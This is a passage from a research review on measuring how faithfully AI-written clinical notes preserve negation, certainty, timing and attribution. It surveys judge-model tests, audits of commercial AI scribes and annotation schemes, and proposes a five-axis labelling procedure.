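Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and the recommended program is the team's own design. The team discloses this in the paper and has released its prompts, test notes and judgements. Fox, a physician, also did the main human check, reviewing ten notes on which the program and the best of the eight designs disagreed. Without knowing which had given which judgement, Fox sided with the program every time. No one outside the team has reviewed the judges' decisions, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions matter.

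The program also resembles the method used to create the test, since both start by listing the transcript's facts. A simpler fact-by-fact checker, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, had a paired discrimination of 0.82 on omissions, so the advantage does not depend on the team's own list of facts.

How much of the improvement comes from listing facts, and how much from letting the model think for longer, is less clear. The team tried several variations on 131 of the omission pairs:

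| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|
| one overall score, no reasoning | 0.57 |
| the same, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 |
| the same, with reasoning but no list | 0.67 |
| the same, with the list and reasoning | 0.70 |
| a separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.79 |

Separate verdicts worked best, but the plain prompt with reasoning did as well on pairs (0.67) as the software-written prompt. The team did not test whether the plain prompt could also flag single notes reliably.

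Detection rates also depend on which model is the judge. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a plain prompt that asked for one score caught 44.9% of omissions at a 9.6% false-alarm rate when the team flagged every score below 10. That is a higher detection rate than either recommended method achieved with the GPT model, but it came with more false alarms, and the team chose the cut-off after seeing the scores. Gemini, too, was much better at finding additions than omissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error is better established than any particular detection rate.

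None of the cut-offs worked on real notes. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, whose errors it had counted in a companion audit. The program flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which the audit had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. With a new cut-off, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Real notes leave out many minor things, so a hospital would have to set the cut-off on its own notes.

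### Planted negation errors

The altered notes in that test mix reversed negations with wrong doses and other changes. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) treats negation errors as a separate category, planting them in chest X-ray reports. These reports describe what the radiologist saw under "Findings" and summarise it under "Impression". In a typical planted error, the findings include emphysema but the impression reads "No evidence of emphysema". The judge therefore has to check a short summary against its source in the same document.

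GPT-4 wrote 828 correct reports and a flawed copy of each, and planted errors in copies of 307 real reports. The errors were negation errors, left/right errors, changes to details such as measurements, and transcription errors. The table gives the results for negation errors on reports not used for training.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
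| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BiomedBERT, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Even the best of these models missed at least a quarter of the negation errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The planted negation errors were also unreliable. A radiologist and a trainee checked a sample and found that GPT-4 had planted a left/right error correctly in 63 of 66 reports but a negation error in only 30 of 48. In most of the other 18, the impression left the finding out instead of contradicting it. The negation category therefore mixes reversals with omissions, and given what Fox and colleagues found, the omissions may have lowered recall. The fine-tuned models trained on the same mixture, so they may have learned to label omissions as negation errors. A test of reversed negation needs a person,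 or at least a fixed rule, to confirm that each planted error reverses a finding.

Sun and colleagues then ran GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Llama on 55,339 real reports, and the two models flagged the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these, 50 for each type, and both confirmed the error in 99. At least one confirmed it in 163, so the radiologists disagreed about 64 reports, nearly a third. Nobody checked the reports that the models had passed, so the share of real errors they missed is unknown.

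### Rules instead of a judge model

A checker for negation does not have to be a language model. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, compare a summary with the patient's record by fixed rules. Their program splits both texts into small claims, each with four parts: a clinical item, what the text reports about it (such as a diagnosis or a prescription), a value and a time. It matches each claim in the summary to the most similar claim in the record and then applies a series of checks, including these:

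- **Negation.** The program looks for cues such as "denies" or "ruled out". The claim fails if the two texts report the same thing about the same item but only one of them negates it.
- **Time.** If the summary puts one event before another, the record must have them in the same order. "Fever resolved before discharge" fails if the record says that the fever lasted until discharge.
- **Numbers.** The values and units must be the same.

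The program marks a claim "Not Supported" if it fails any check. It always gives the same answer for the same text, and a person can see which rule a claim broke.

The negation check should catch the chest pain in Mrs A's first summary, because the note denies it. But the heart failure claim would pass, because neither the note's "possible heart failure" nor the summary's "heart failure" contains a negation cue. None of the checks tests for doubt or for whose illness it is, so the mother's breast cancer could pass as the patient's. The time check compares the order of events, so it is unlikely to catch a past pneumonia that the summary lists as current without a date.

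The matching step can also cause errors. If a patient denied chest pain on Monday and developed it on Tuesday, the program might compare Tuesday's claim with Monday's denial.

Zeba and colleagues tested the program on 3,786 claims from 104 model-written hospital summaries and report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. These figures combine all the checks, so they don't show how well the negation rule works on its own. The summaries contained whatever errors the model made, so a planted-error test would measure each rule better.

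### Medical errors and false alarms

The best-known collection of planted medical errors, MEDEC, has 3,848 clinical texts. Each is either correct or contains one error inserted by a clinically trained annotator, such as the wrong diagnosis for the symptoms described. The texts have no source document, so a judge has to rely on medical knowledge. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 925 of the texts and compared them with two doctors from an earlier study. The models did best when the prompt contained ten solved examples similar to the text being checked.

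None of the planted errors is a negation, but a judge can still make negation errors while looking for them. The researchers sorted the cases in which GPT-4.1 misjudged which sentence, if any, was wrong. They attributed to negation 72 of the 274 mistakes (26%) that the model made with the similar examples in its prompt, as when it misread a phrase like "no evidence of".

The models differ greatly in a way that their accuracy figures don't show. The false-alarm rates in the table are estimates based on the paper's accuracy figures and its detection rates for each type of error. For GPT-4.1, the estimate matches the 21% reported in the paper. The doctors' figures are rougher because each doctor read only part of the set, and they are based on the assumption that half of the texts each doctor read contained an error.

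| Reviewer | Accuracy | Flawed texts flagged | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 95% | 48% |
| Doctor 1 | 80% | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | about 71% | about 28% |

GPT-5 found nearly every error but also flagged about half of the correct texts. If 100 of every 1,000 texts contained an error, it would flag 95 of those and about 430 of the correct ones. Fox and colleagues got similar results with their own judge on 300 MEDEC texts. A yes/no prompt flagged 88% of the flawed texts and 53% of the correct ones, and also asking the judge to check for completeness raised these rates to 97% and 73%. MEDEC contains no omissions, so the extra request only made the judge flag more texts, both flawed and correct.

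Clinical notes are hard to judge partly because they follow conventions that look like errors to a general-purpose checker. A doctor who says "heart sounds clear" may write "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs". Composo prompts its commercial judge to accept this, along with a stock list of denied symptoms if the doctor asked about the patient's general health. This avoids many false alarms but also lets through a denial of a specific symptom that nobody asked about. The choice of criterion can greatly change the result. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vachhani and colleagues in which the same hallucination judge, on the same 100 notes, found errors at a rate of 35.2% under one definition and 9.1% under another.

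### How well physicians catch planted errors

The two MEDEC doctors agreed on only 69% of the texts they both read, so even experts find this task hard. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on how well physicians find omissions, which vary with the task. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients by Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and wrong statements. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions in a study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026). Radiologists looking for missing words in reports, an easier task, found 62% on average, but individual readers ranged from 42% to 92%.

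The best automatic methods, at 25% to 37%, are in the same range as physicians working without the source and below those who had it. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Fox and colleagues quote the physicians' figures without false-alarm rates. But people in Biro's study were not especially poor at detecting omissions, as the judges were, so a physician who reads only the notes a judge has flagged would miss omissions they might have caught by reading every note.

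## Audits of AI-written clinical notes

Because researchers choose which errors to plant, planted errors don't show which ones language models make unprompted, or how often. To find that out, someone has to read the models' notes against a source. Several teams have done this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that spread comes from how the reviewers counted errors. The audits also seldom recorded the assertion status of the facts the models got wrong, so it takes some work to tell how many errors were the kind in Mrs A's summary.

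### What the reviewers found

In the largest audit, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, about 190. They also found that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the audit, reports that the doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. That is about 84 sentences, or one in every 155 checked. The notes came from 18 experimental set-ups, so the rates don't describe any one product. Most of the audit's authors work for a company that makes an AI scribe.

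In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found errors far more often. They picked 100 visits at random from a San Francisco emergency department and had GPT-4 turn each doctor's note into a discharge summary, instructing it to add nothing. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary against the note, section by section, and settled disagreements by consensus.

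Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors. Ten percent contradicted the note, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out something relevant. For the older GPT-3.5, 10% were free of errors.

Many of the 48 hallucinations stem partly from the study's design. In 15 of them, GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy. The most dangerous error in the study was one of these. The summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Another 24 added follow-up appointments or advice about when to come back that the note did not contain, though the advice was often sensible. Without these two kinds of error, 47% of the summaries would have been error-free.

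Both GPT models date from 2023. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried a commercial scribe on 7,545 visits and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and, in 9.3%, real remarks that did not belong in the note or came from someone else. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, and 5.3% contained an error that they thought could cause serious harm. They rated notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed details they had forgotten.

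The most recent audit is by the team that ran the planted-error tests of judges with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes in June and August 2026. Of the consultations, 57 were British recordings with actors as patients, 45 were American clinic visits and 40 were scripts that the team wrote. Language models did most of the reviewing:

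1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. Eleven readings looked for one kind of error each and the last looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each of the 5,898, with the full note and transcript in front of them.
3. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed.

This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The same mistake could be counted in more than one reading, and the team estimates that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The scribes had no access to patient records, which hospitals often connect to such software. When the team excluded invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have prevented, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

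The three products had errors in 21%, 40% and 42% of their notes. These rates don't rank the products fairly, because the first received typed transcripts and the other two received audio.

### Which errors changed a fact's status

None of these audits sorted its errors by assertion status, but the published categories and examples allow a rough sorting. Fox and colleagues grouped similar errors into 17 clusters. The table regroups those clusters by assertion status, on the assumption that each cluster's description fits every error in it.

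| What went wrong | Example | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| planned, optional or withdrawn care recorded as done | a heart tracing still to be booked, recorded as performed | 57 |
| illness assigned to the wrong relative | a grandmother's cancer recorded as the mother's | 18 |
| present finding recorded as absent | swollen, red knees, recorded as no swelling or redness | 16 |
| urgent warning weakened | sudden weight gain should prompt an urgent call, recorded as a reason to book a routine visit | 10 |
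| invented date | "yesterday" turned into a calendar date | 65 |
| patient's account recorded as the doctor's observation | examination findings from a telephone call | 55 |
| fact left out | a working diagnosis of gastroenteritis | 69 |
| invented identity or distorted test value | a patient named after a chemotherapy drug | 114 |
| cannot be placed | see below | 214 |

The first four rows are errors of assertion status and total 101 findings (16%). The true share is probably higher, because 214 findings (35%) cannot be classified. Of these, 55 did not fit any cluster and 159 are in three clusters that mix different errors. The largest of these three, with 111 findings, covers allergies and medicines. In some of its notes, the scribe left out the patient's answer about allergies. In another, the answer was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest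 pain who might have needed aspirin urgently. Fox and colleagues have published the transcript evidence for all 618 findings, so another team could classify each one.

The number of findings in a row is weak evidence of how common that error is. For example, all 18 findings about relatives came from one consultation, written up by one product.

The usual list of statuses does not show whether a clinician observed a finding or the patient reported it. If a patient describes a rash over the telephone, a note that records the rash has the right condition, person and time. But if the note lists the rash under "physical examination", the next doctor will think a colleague saw it. A test that labels only whether the rash is present would miss this error.

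The first row includes an American consultation in which the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One product's note reads "Thumb spica applied", and a second product also recorded the splint as treatment given. The audit team could not place the error in its scheme, which it had built from published classifications. The scribe did not invent the splint, since the doctor mentioned it, but the error was more than a missed "not", because the doctor had only proposed the splint and the note says that the patient received it.

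The scribe got the splint's status over time wrong. The transcript mentions the splint twice, first as a plan and then as something ruled out. A program could label both mentions correctly and still produce the wrong note if it didn't treat the later statement as replacing the earlier one. The annotated corpora of clinical notes contain few examples of this, because doctors usually write down only their final decision. People often correct themselves when they speak, so a test for scribes needs to include such cases. The 11 findings from this case reflect only about two distinct errors, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

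The ten inaccuracies in the San Francisco study are easier to classify. They fall into six categories, and the published example for each is an error of status.

| What the note recorded | What GPT-4's summary said | Errors in the category |
|---|---|---|
| follow-up appointments already booked | the patient should arrange them | 3 |
| an eye-movement test for dizziness was negative | it was positive | 2 |
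| a plan to await test results, later replaced by discharge | the earlier plan was the final one | 2 |
| a painkiller ordered but never given | the patient received it | 1 |
| an abnormal pelvic scan | the scan was normal | 1 |
| the patient had never smoked | the patient was a former smoker | 1 |

If the other errors in each category resemble the example, four of the ten involve negation and six confuse what was planned with what was done, or an earlier plan with the final one. The confusion can go either way, since the model described appointments that were already arranged as still to be made.

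The study defined hallucinations as having no counterpart in the note, so the 48 hallucinations had no original status to change. Of the 64 omissions, six were negative findings, such as a normal abdominal examination, and 13 were abnormal examination findings. The other 45 were categorized only by topic, such as imaging or past illness. Reviewers' comments sometimes make the status of the omitted information clear, as with a "presumptive" diagnosis of menstrual cramps, but often they do not. For example, "No mention of allergies" could mean that GPT-4 left out an allergy or a statement that the patient had none.

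Taylor and colleagues publish 24 examples of errors but no count for each type. Six of these are errors of status. In one, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. In another, it wrote "take for one month" for a drug that the patient should continue only under certain conditions. The other four concern time. In one of them, the scribe confused a medicine stopped years ago with one stopped the day before.

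Two more examples credit a remark to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, explains how such mix-ups lead to errors of status. A scribe that credits a doctor's question to the patient can turn "any chest pain?" into a reported symptom, and one that confuses the patient with a relative can record a family illness as the patient's own.

Four of Taylor's 24 examples cannot be classified. The most troubling is "Incorrectly stated that the patient has diabetes", which a physician rated 4 out of 5 for potential harm. The patient might have denied having diabetes, the doctor might have been considering it, a parent might have had it, or the scribe might have made it up. These errors have different causes and would need different fixes.

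Two other studies offer limited evidence on how often plain negations go wrong. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, sorted 19 hallucinations into four types and found 12 contextual errors, six fabrications, one error of cause and no negation errors. With only 19 errors, the true share of negation errors could still be as high as 15%, and "contextual" may cover other changes of status. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also uses video, on simulated consultations about patients' medicines. The scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 items incorrectly, including one clear reversal in which a prawn allergy became "nil known".

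Overstated certainty is the hardest error to count. Fox and colleagues devoted one reading to finding plans or possibilities that a note presented as done or definite. It produced 552 candidates, but only 25 (4.5%) survived attempts to refute them, compared with 32% of candidate errors in doses and measurements. A dose can be checked directly against the transcript, but deciding whether a doctor's "I think" was firm enough to justify a plain diagnosis takes judgement. The models were also told to refute anything they defensibly could, so the low count reflects how the review was done more than how often the scribes overstated certainty.

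### Why published rates differ

The most basic reason is that the audits count different things.

| Audit | Unit | Wrong or invented content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | sentences | 1.47% of the note's | 3.45% of the transcript's |
| the scribe with video | items of information | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | notes | 11.5% hallucinated | 18% |
| Williams and colleagues | summaries | 42% hallucinated | 47% |

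A low rate per sentence can mean a high rate per note. Suppose that every sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination and that a note has 30 sentences. The share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 0.36

or 36%, close to the rate in San Francisco. Real errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the share would be somewhat lower, but the two studies may disagree much less than 1.47% and 42% suggest.

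Other studies report omissions as a share of all errors, a share that also depends on how many other errors the reviewers find. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in three earlier audits but only 23% in *One note in three*. The results are much closer when measured as a share of notes, with Fox and colleagues finding an omission in 15.4% of notes, against Taylor's 18%. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports errors per consultation, so its results cannot be compared with any of these figures.

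An audit's results also depend on how it defines an error and which source it uses. Williams and colleagues compared each summary with the doctor's written note. A summary that included a doctor's spoken advice to come back if the pain got worse would count as a hallucination if the doctor had not written the advice down. Fox and colleagues compared notes with the transcript, so the same advice would count as supported. Taylor's physicians compared notes with what they would have written themselves, so a detail that one physician considered an omission might have been acceptable to another.

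Reviewers also disagree about where a fact has to appear. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 omissions that their models had rejected and found that the models had rejected 10 of them because the fact was elsewhere in the note. A clinician who didn't find a drug allergy under "Allergies" might well call it missing, even if it was in the history.

The reviewer's strictness had the largest effect. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing 115 of their notes, which had 1,295 proposed errors. Under the strict instruction, the model was told to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible. Under the lenient one, it was told to consider whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for something minor.

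| Reviewer | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| both, with a third model to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

On the same notes, changing the instruction raised the rate from about one note in four to nearly all, and changing the model while keeping the strict instruction doubled it. "One note in three" is therefore the rate under one strict standard, as stated in the paper.

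Physicians cannot easily say which standard is right. Two physicians, one of whom was an author, reviewed 33 of the 618 findings and upheld 32. They also reviewed 13 errors that they did not know the models had rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. This could mean that the strict standard throws out many genuine errors, or that physicians tend to accept whatever error they are shown. A vendor's 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues suggests that physicians are much less alert to errors when nobody points them out. Clinicians reading AI-written notes unaided found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes.

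Severity ratings vary for similar reasons. Asgari's doctors called 44% of hallucinations serious, and Fox and colleagues graded 77% of their findings critical. But the models in Fox's audit had already discarded thousands of minor errors, so we would expect a high share of serious ones. In San Francisco, the average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, and three of the 122 errors scored 4 or more. The low average suggests that a typical error has little potential for harm, but it would hardly change if one more summary wrongly said that a patient with a migraine had had a stroke.

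### Scribes in everyday use

None of these audits counted errors in clinicians' own notes on the same visits, so they cannot show whether AI scribes make records worse. The few comparisons that Fox and colleagues cite favour clinicians. In one study, blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes below human notes on every aspect of quality. In a vendor's study, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

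Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people complained of errors in their records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) calls it unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians. Its evidence on errors is 44 accounts that people chose to send in, so it can't show how common each kind of error is. One patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed that a summary contained a diagnosis they did not have. The record was eventually corrected, and staff described the mistake as a typo. Another patient, who had a communication disability, found that the notes did not reflect what they had meant to say.

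The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes another case from Healthwatch. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", which reversed the meaning. According to the article, 27 scribes are in use across the health service in England.

Patients noticed several of these errors, although checking the note is the clinician's job. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, so that review is the main safeguard. It is hard to measure how carefully clinicians review notes. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in the scribe's drafts and left 15% of the drafts untouched. Some of the unedited drafts may have needed no changes, and the editing figures do not show whether anyone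 read them closely.

NHS England tells hospitals and surgeries to obtain a supplier's error rate before they adopt an AI scribe, but its guidance doesn't say how to measure that rate. One supplier could report errors per sentence and another could report errors per note, and the first would look many times safer.

Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the notes. Among the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably had appointments without one, but a patient who doesn't know that software wrote the note has less reason to look for a missing "null".

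## An error scheme and annotation procedure for faithfulness tests

The audits of AI-written notes do not show how many errors were lost negations or lost hedges, because the reviewers classified errors in other ways. Research on clinical summaries has no agreed way to classify them. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies. Half analysed errors, but their definitions varied widely, and only one study assessed the risk to patients.

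A test of whether models preserve assertion status needs an error category for each way of losing it: reversed negation, overstated certainty, wrong time, wrong person and lost condition. A lost condition means that the output states as fact something the source says only conditionally, as with Mrs A's fever.

### What existing lists separate

Researchers used to mark news summaries as either factual or not. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides the errors into seven types. Three concern a single statement. A predicate error gives the wrong relation between people or things, an entity error gives the wrong person or thing, and a circumstance error gives the wrong circumstances, including time, place and modality (how certain or possible something is). The other four types are unclear references, wrong links between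 statements, content missing from the article, and sentences too ungrammatical to understand.

The sentence "She has heart failure, pneumonia and breast cancer" in Mrs A's summary leaves out both "possible" and "history of", which are both circumstance errors. An annotator would therefore mark it once for circumstance, and once for entity because the cancer is her mother's. The invented chest pain would probably count as a predicate error, like the claim that a regulator rejected a vaccine it had approved.

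Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, list 12 types of medical hallucination. Most concern medical knowledge or reasoning, such as recommending a drug that doesn't exist. The type closest to a faithfulness error is "input-conflicting", which covers any conflict with the material the model received. One example is a clear reversed negation, in which a written report describes a suspicious liver lesion and the model's output describes the scan as showing no abnormality. They class this as an error in combining images with text. They also reproduce a shorter list by other researchers that includes a type for wrong times.

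Another of their examples, taken from an earlier study, shows that negation can confuse the people who label errors. A patient "denies any orthopnea, PND, edema or palpitations", and the summary says that she denied leg swelling. In the example, leg swelling is labeled a hallucinated symptom because edema can be swelling anywhere in the body. But a patient with no swelling anywhere has no swelling in her legs, so the note supports the summary. The label would be right if the note said she had edema and the summary said she had leg swelling, because the swelling might be somewhere else.

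The general benchmark *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked hallucinated words. Its 6,461 texts include summaries, translations and answers to questions. Some of the original datasets sorted errors into types, but *SHAM-Bench* labels each word only as hallucinated or not.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the error lists of many benchmarks and found that types with similar names do not match one to one, so renaming existing labels would not supply the missing distinctions. Of the lists they compared, the one from TofuEval, a benchmark for dialogue summaries, is closest to assertion status because it includes a type called "tense/modality error".

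The table shows the closest match for each error in four of these lists. The TofuEval matches are based only on the names of its types.

| Error | Pagnoni and colleagues | Kim, Jeong and colleagues | TofuEval | Huang and Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reversed negation | predicate | input-conflicting | contradiction | hallucinated |
| overstated certainty | circumstance | input-conflicting | tense/modality | hallucinated |
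| wrong time | circumstance | input-conflicting | tense/modality | hallucinated |
| wrong person | entity | input-conflicting | mis-referencing | hallucinated |
| lost condition | circumstance | input-conflicting | no clear place | hallucinated |

None of the four lists has a type that covers only one of the five errors. More specialised lists do better. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking discharge summaries against patients' records, includes reversed negation and wrong time among its seven types. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judge models with six questions about certainty, but its first question covers claims that the source expresses as "uncertain, tentative, or conditional", so a lost hedge and a lost condition would get the same answer.

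### Event factuality

Linguists have a finer scheme for news, which labels event factuality. This is whether a text presents an event as having happened, not having happened, or being uncertain. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008), in *From structure to interpretation*, labelled 8,837 events in 208 documents with a polarity and a degree of certainty, and published the corpus as *FactBank 1.0* (2009). The table uses invented medical examples.

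| Certainty | Positive | Negative | No polarity given |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | "she has pneumonia" | "no pneumonia" | "she knows whether it is pneumonia" |
| probable | "likely pneumonia" | "pneumonia is unlikely" | – |
| possible | "possible pneumonia" | "may not be pneumonia" | – |
| unknown | – | – | "tested for pneumonia" |

A single list of statuses has no good place for "pneumonia is unlikely", which is both negative and uncertain.

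The annotators decided the degree of certainty by asking what the writer could add without a contradiction:

1. Could the writer add either that it is certainly so or that it is certainly not so? If both fit, the text leaves the matter open. "We tested her for pneumonia" can continue either way.
2. If not, could the writer add that the opposite is possible? If that clashes, the statement is certain.
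3. If it doesn't clash, could the writer add that the opposite is probable? "Likely pneumonia, but probably something else" clashes, so "likely" means probable. "Possible pneumonia, but probably something else" makes sense, so "possible" means only possible.

Kappa for FactBank's final values was 0.82, measured on 30% of the events. Saurí and Pustejovsky compare this with a study by Rubin that used five levels of certainty, where kappa was 0.15 at first and 0.41 after the annotators received stricter instructions. The tests may explain part of the gap, and so may FactBank's three-stage procedure, in which adjudicators settled the disagreements in each stage before the next one began.

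Even then, about two thirds of the disagreements the researchers examined came from sentences with two reasonable readings. In one, an investigator is the source for a report that the authorities want to question a woman who "allegedly traveled" with a suspect. It is unclear whether the investigator is the source for both claims or only for the journey.

Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, show why the nearest cue can mislead. In "Several EU member states will continue to allow passengers to carry duty-free drinks", passengers do carry drinks. If the states "continue to refuse to allow" it, passengers don't. If the states "may refuse to allow" it, the matter is uncertain. The word closest to "passengers to carry" is "allow" in all three versions. Their program, which works through these layers of verbs, had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.80 and a macro-averaged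 F1 of 0.70.

### Five axes for each fact

A faithfulness test can take polarity and certainty from event factuality, and time, person and condition from clinical schemes that give each property its own slot. Annotators record each source fact on these five axes twice, once for the source and once for the output.

| Axis | Values | Error if the output differs |
|---|---|---|
| polarity | present, absent | reversed negation |
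| certainty | certain, probable, possible, open | overstated or understated certainty |
| time | past, current, future | wrong time |
| person | patient, relative, someone else | wrong person |
| condition | none, or the condition itself | lost, added or changed condition |

"Open" means that the text neither affirms nor denies the fact, so there is no polarity to compare. The output can also be marked "not mentioned", which distinguishes an omission from a change. A statement that appears only in the output, such as an invented "no known drug allergies", gets its own row, with the source marked "not mentioned".

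The table applies the scheme to Mrs A's summary. An arrow shows where the output differs from the note.

| Fact | Polarity | Certainty | Time | Person | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breathlessness | present | certain | current | patient | none |
| chest pain | absent → present | certain | current | patient | none |
| heart failure | present | possible → certain | current | patient | none |
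| pneumonia | present | certain | past → current | patient | none |
| breast cancer | present | certain | past → current | mother → patient | none |
| fever | – | open → certain | future → current | patient | if it develops → none |
| echocardiogram | not mentioned | | | | |

The summary preserves one of the seven facts, changes five and leaves out one. The five changed facts contain eight errors: three of time, two of certainty, and one each of polarity, person and condition. Testers should publish both counts, because one changed fact, such as the fever, can contain several errors.

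With this scheme, annotators never have to name an error, because a program can work out the type from the two sets of values. Naming errors is hard. FRANK's annotators had a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the type of error, even for sentences that all three considered wrong. Recording values might be more reliable, but that needs testing.

Comparing values also means annotators don't have to mark the wrong words in the output, as they do for many benchmarks. If the output drops the word "possible" from a finding, there is nothing to mark, and even when there is, people choose different stretches of text. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's marks with those of the majority of the others on 154 English answers. The average F1 was 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for overlapping characters.

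The certainty axis has to cover both increases and decreases in certainty. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses documents built around a claim that may be false or controversial, and tests whether a model's summary keeps it. Its rubric has a separate label for summaries that weaken the claim. If the document says a study "proved" something false, a summary saying the study "suggests" it may be closer to the truth but less faithful.

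### The annotation procedure

1. Write guidelines with rulings on borderline cases, try them on a few texts and revise them. Then fix them before the main work starts.
2. List the facts in each source before anyone sees an output.
3. Have two annotators separately record the source values for each fact.
4. Have an adjudicator settle the disagreements.
5. Have two annotators separately record the output values and list any additions, and have the adjudicator settle those too.
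6. Compare the values by program.
7. Have someone who knows the subject grade the severity of each error.

The hard cases in earlier studies are a good starting point for the guidelines. The rulings below are proposals, and a test with a different purpose might need others.

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| "afebrile" | The fever is absent, although the note has no separate negating word. |
| "his dyspnea resolved" | The breathlessness is present and past. A summary may also say that he is not breathless now. |
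| "denies dyspnea on exertion" | The breathlessness is absent, and the condition is "on exertion". |
| "edema, likely due to noncompliance" | List two facts. The swelling is certain and its cause is probable. |
| "patient does not know if she has a fever" | The fever is open. |
| childhood asthma that got worse yesterday | List two current facts, the disease and the flare-up. |
| a treatment that the doctor proposes and then withdraws | Use the last statement. |
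| "denies any edema", summarised as "no leg swelling" | The output preserves the fact, because the denial covers the legs. |

Listing the source's facts before reading the output keeps the output from influencing which facts annotators check. Someone who has just read a fluent summary will look for its claims in the source and may not notice what it left out. Checking fact by fact also helped judge models find omissions.

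The source labels can also be reused. For 500 facts, two annotators filling in five axes produce 5,000 source labels. Each new model then needs up to 5,000 output labels, but nobody has to read the sources from scratch. The software should not fill in "present", "certain" and "current" in advance, because annotators working quickly already tend to label doubtful conditions as present.

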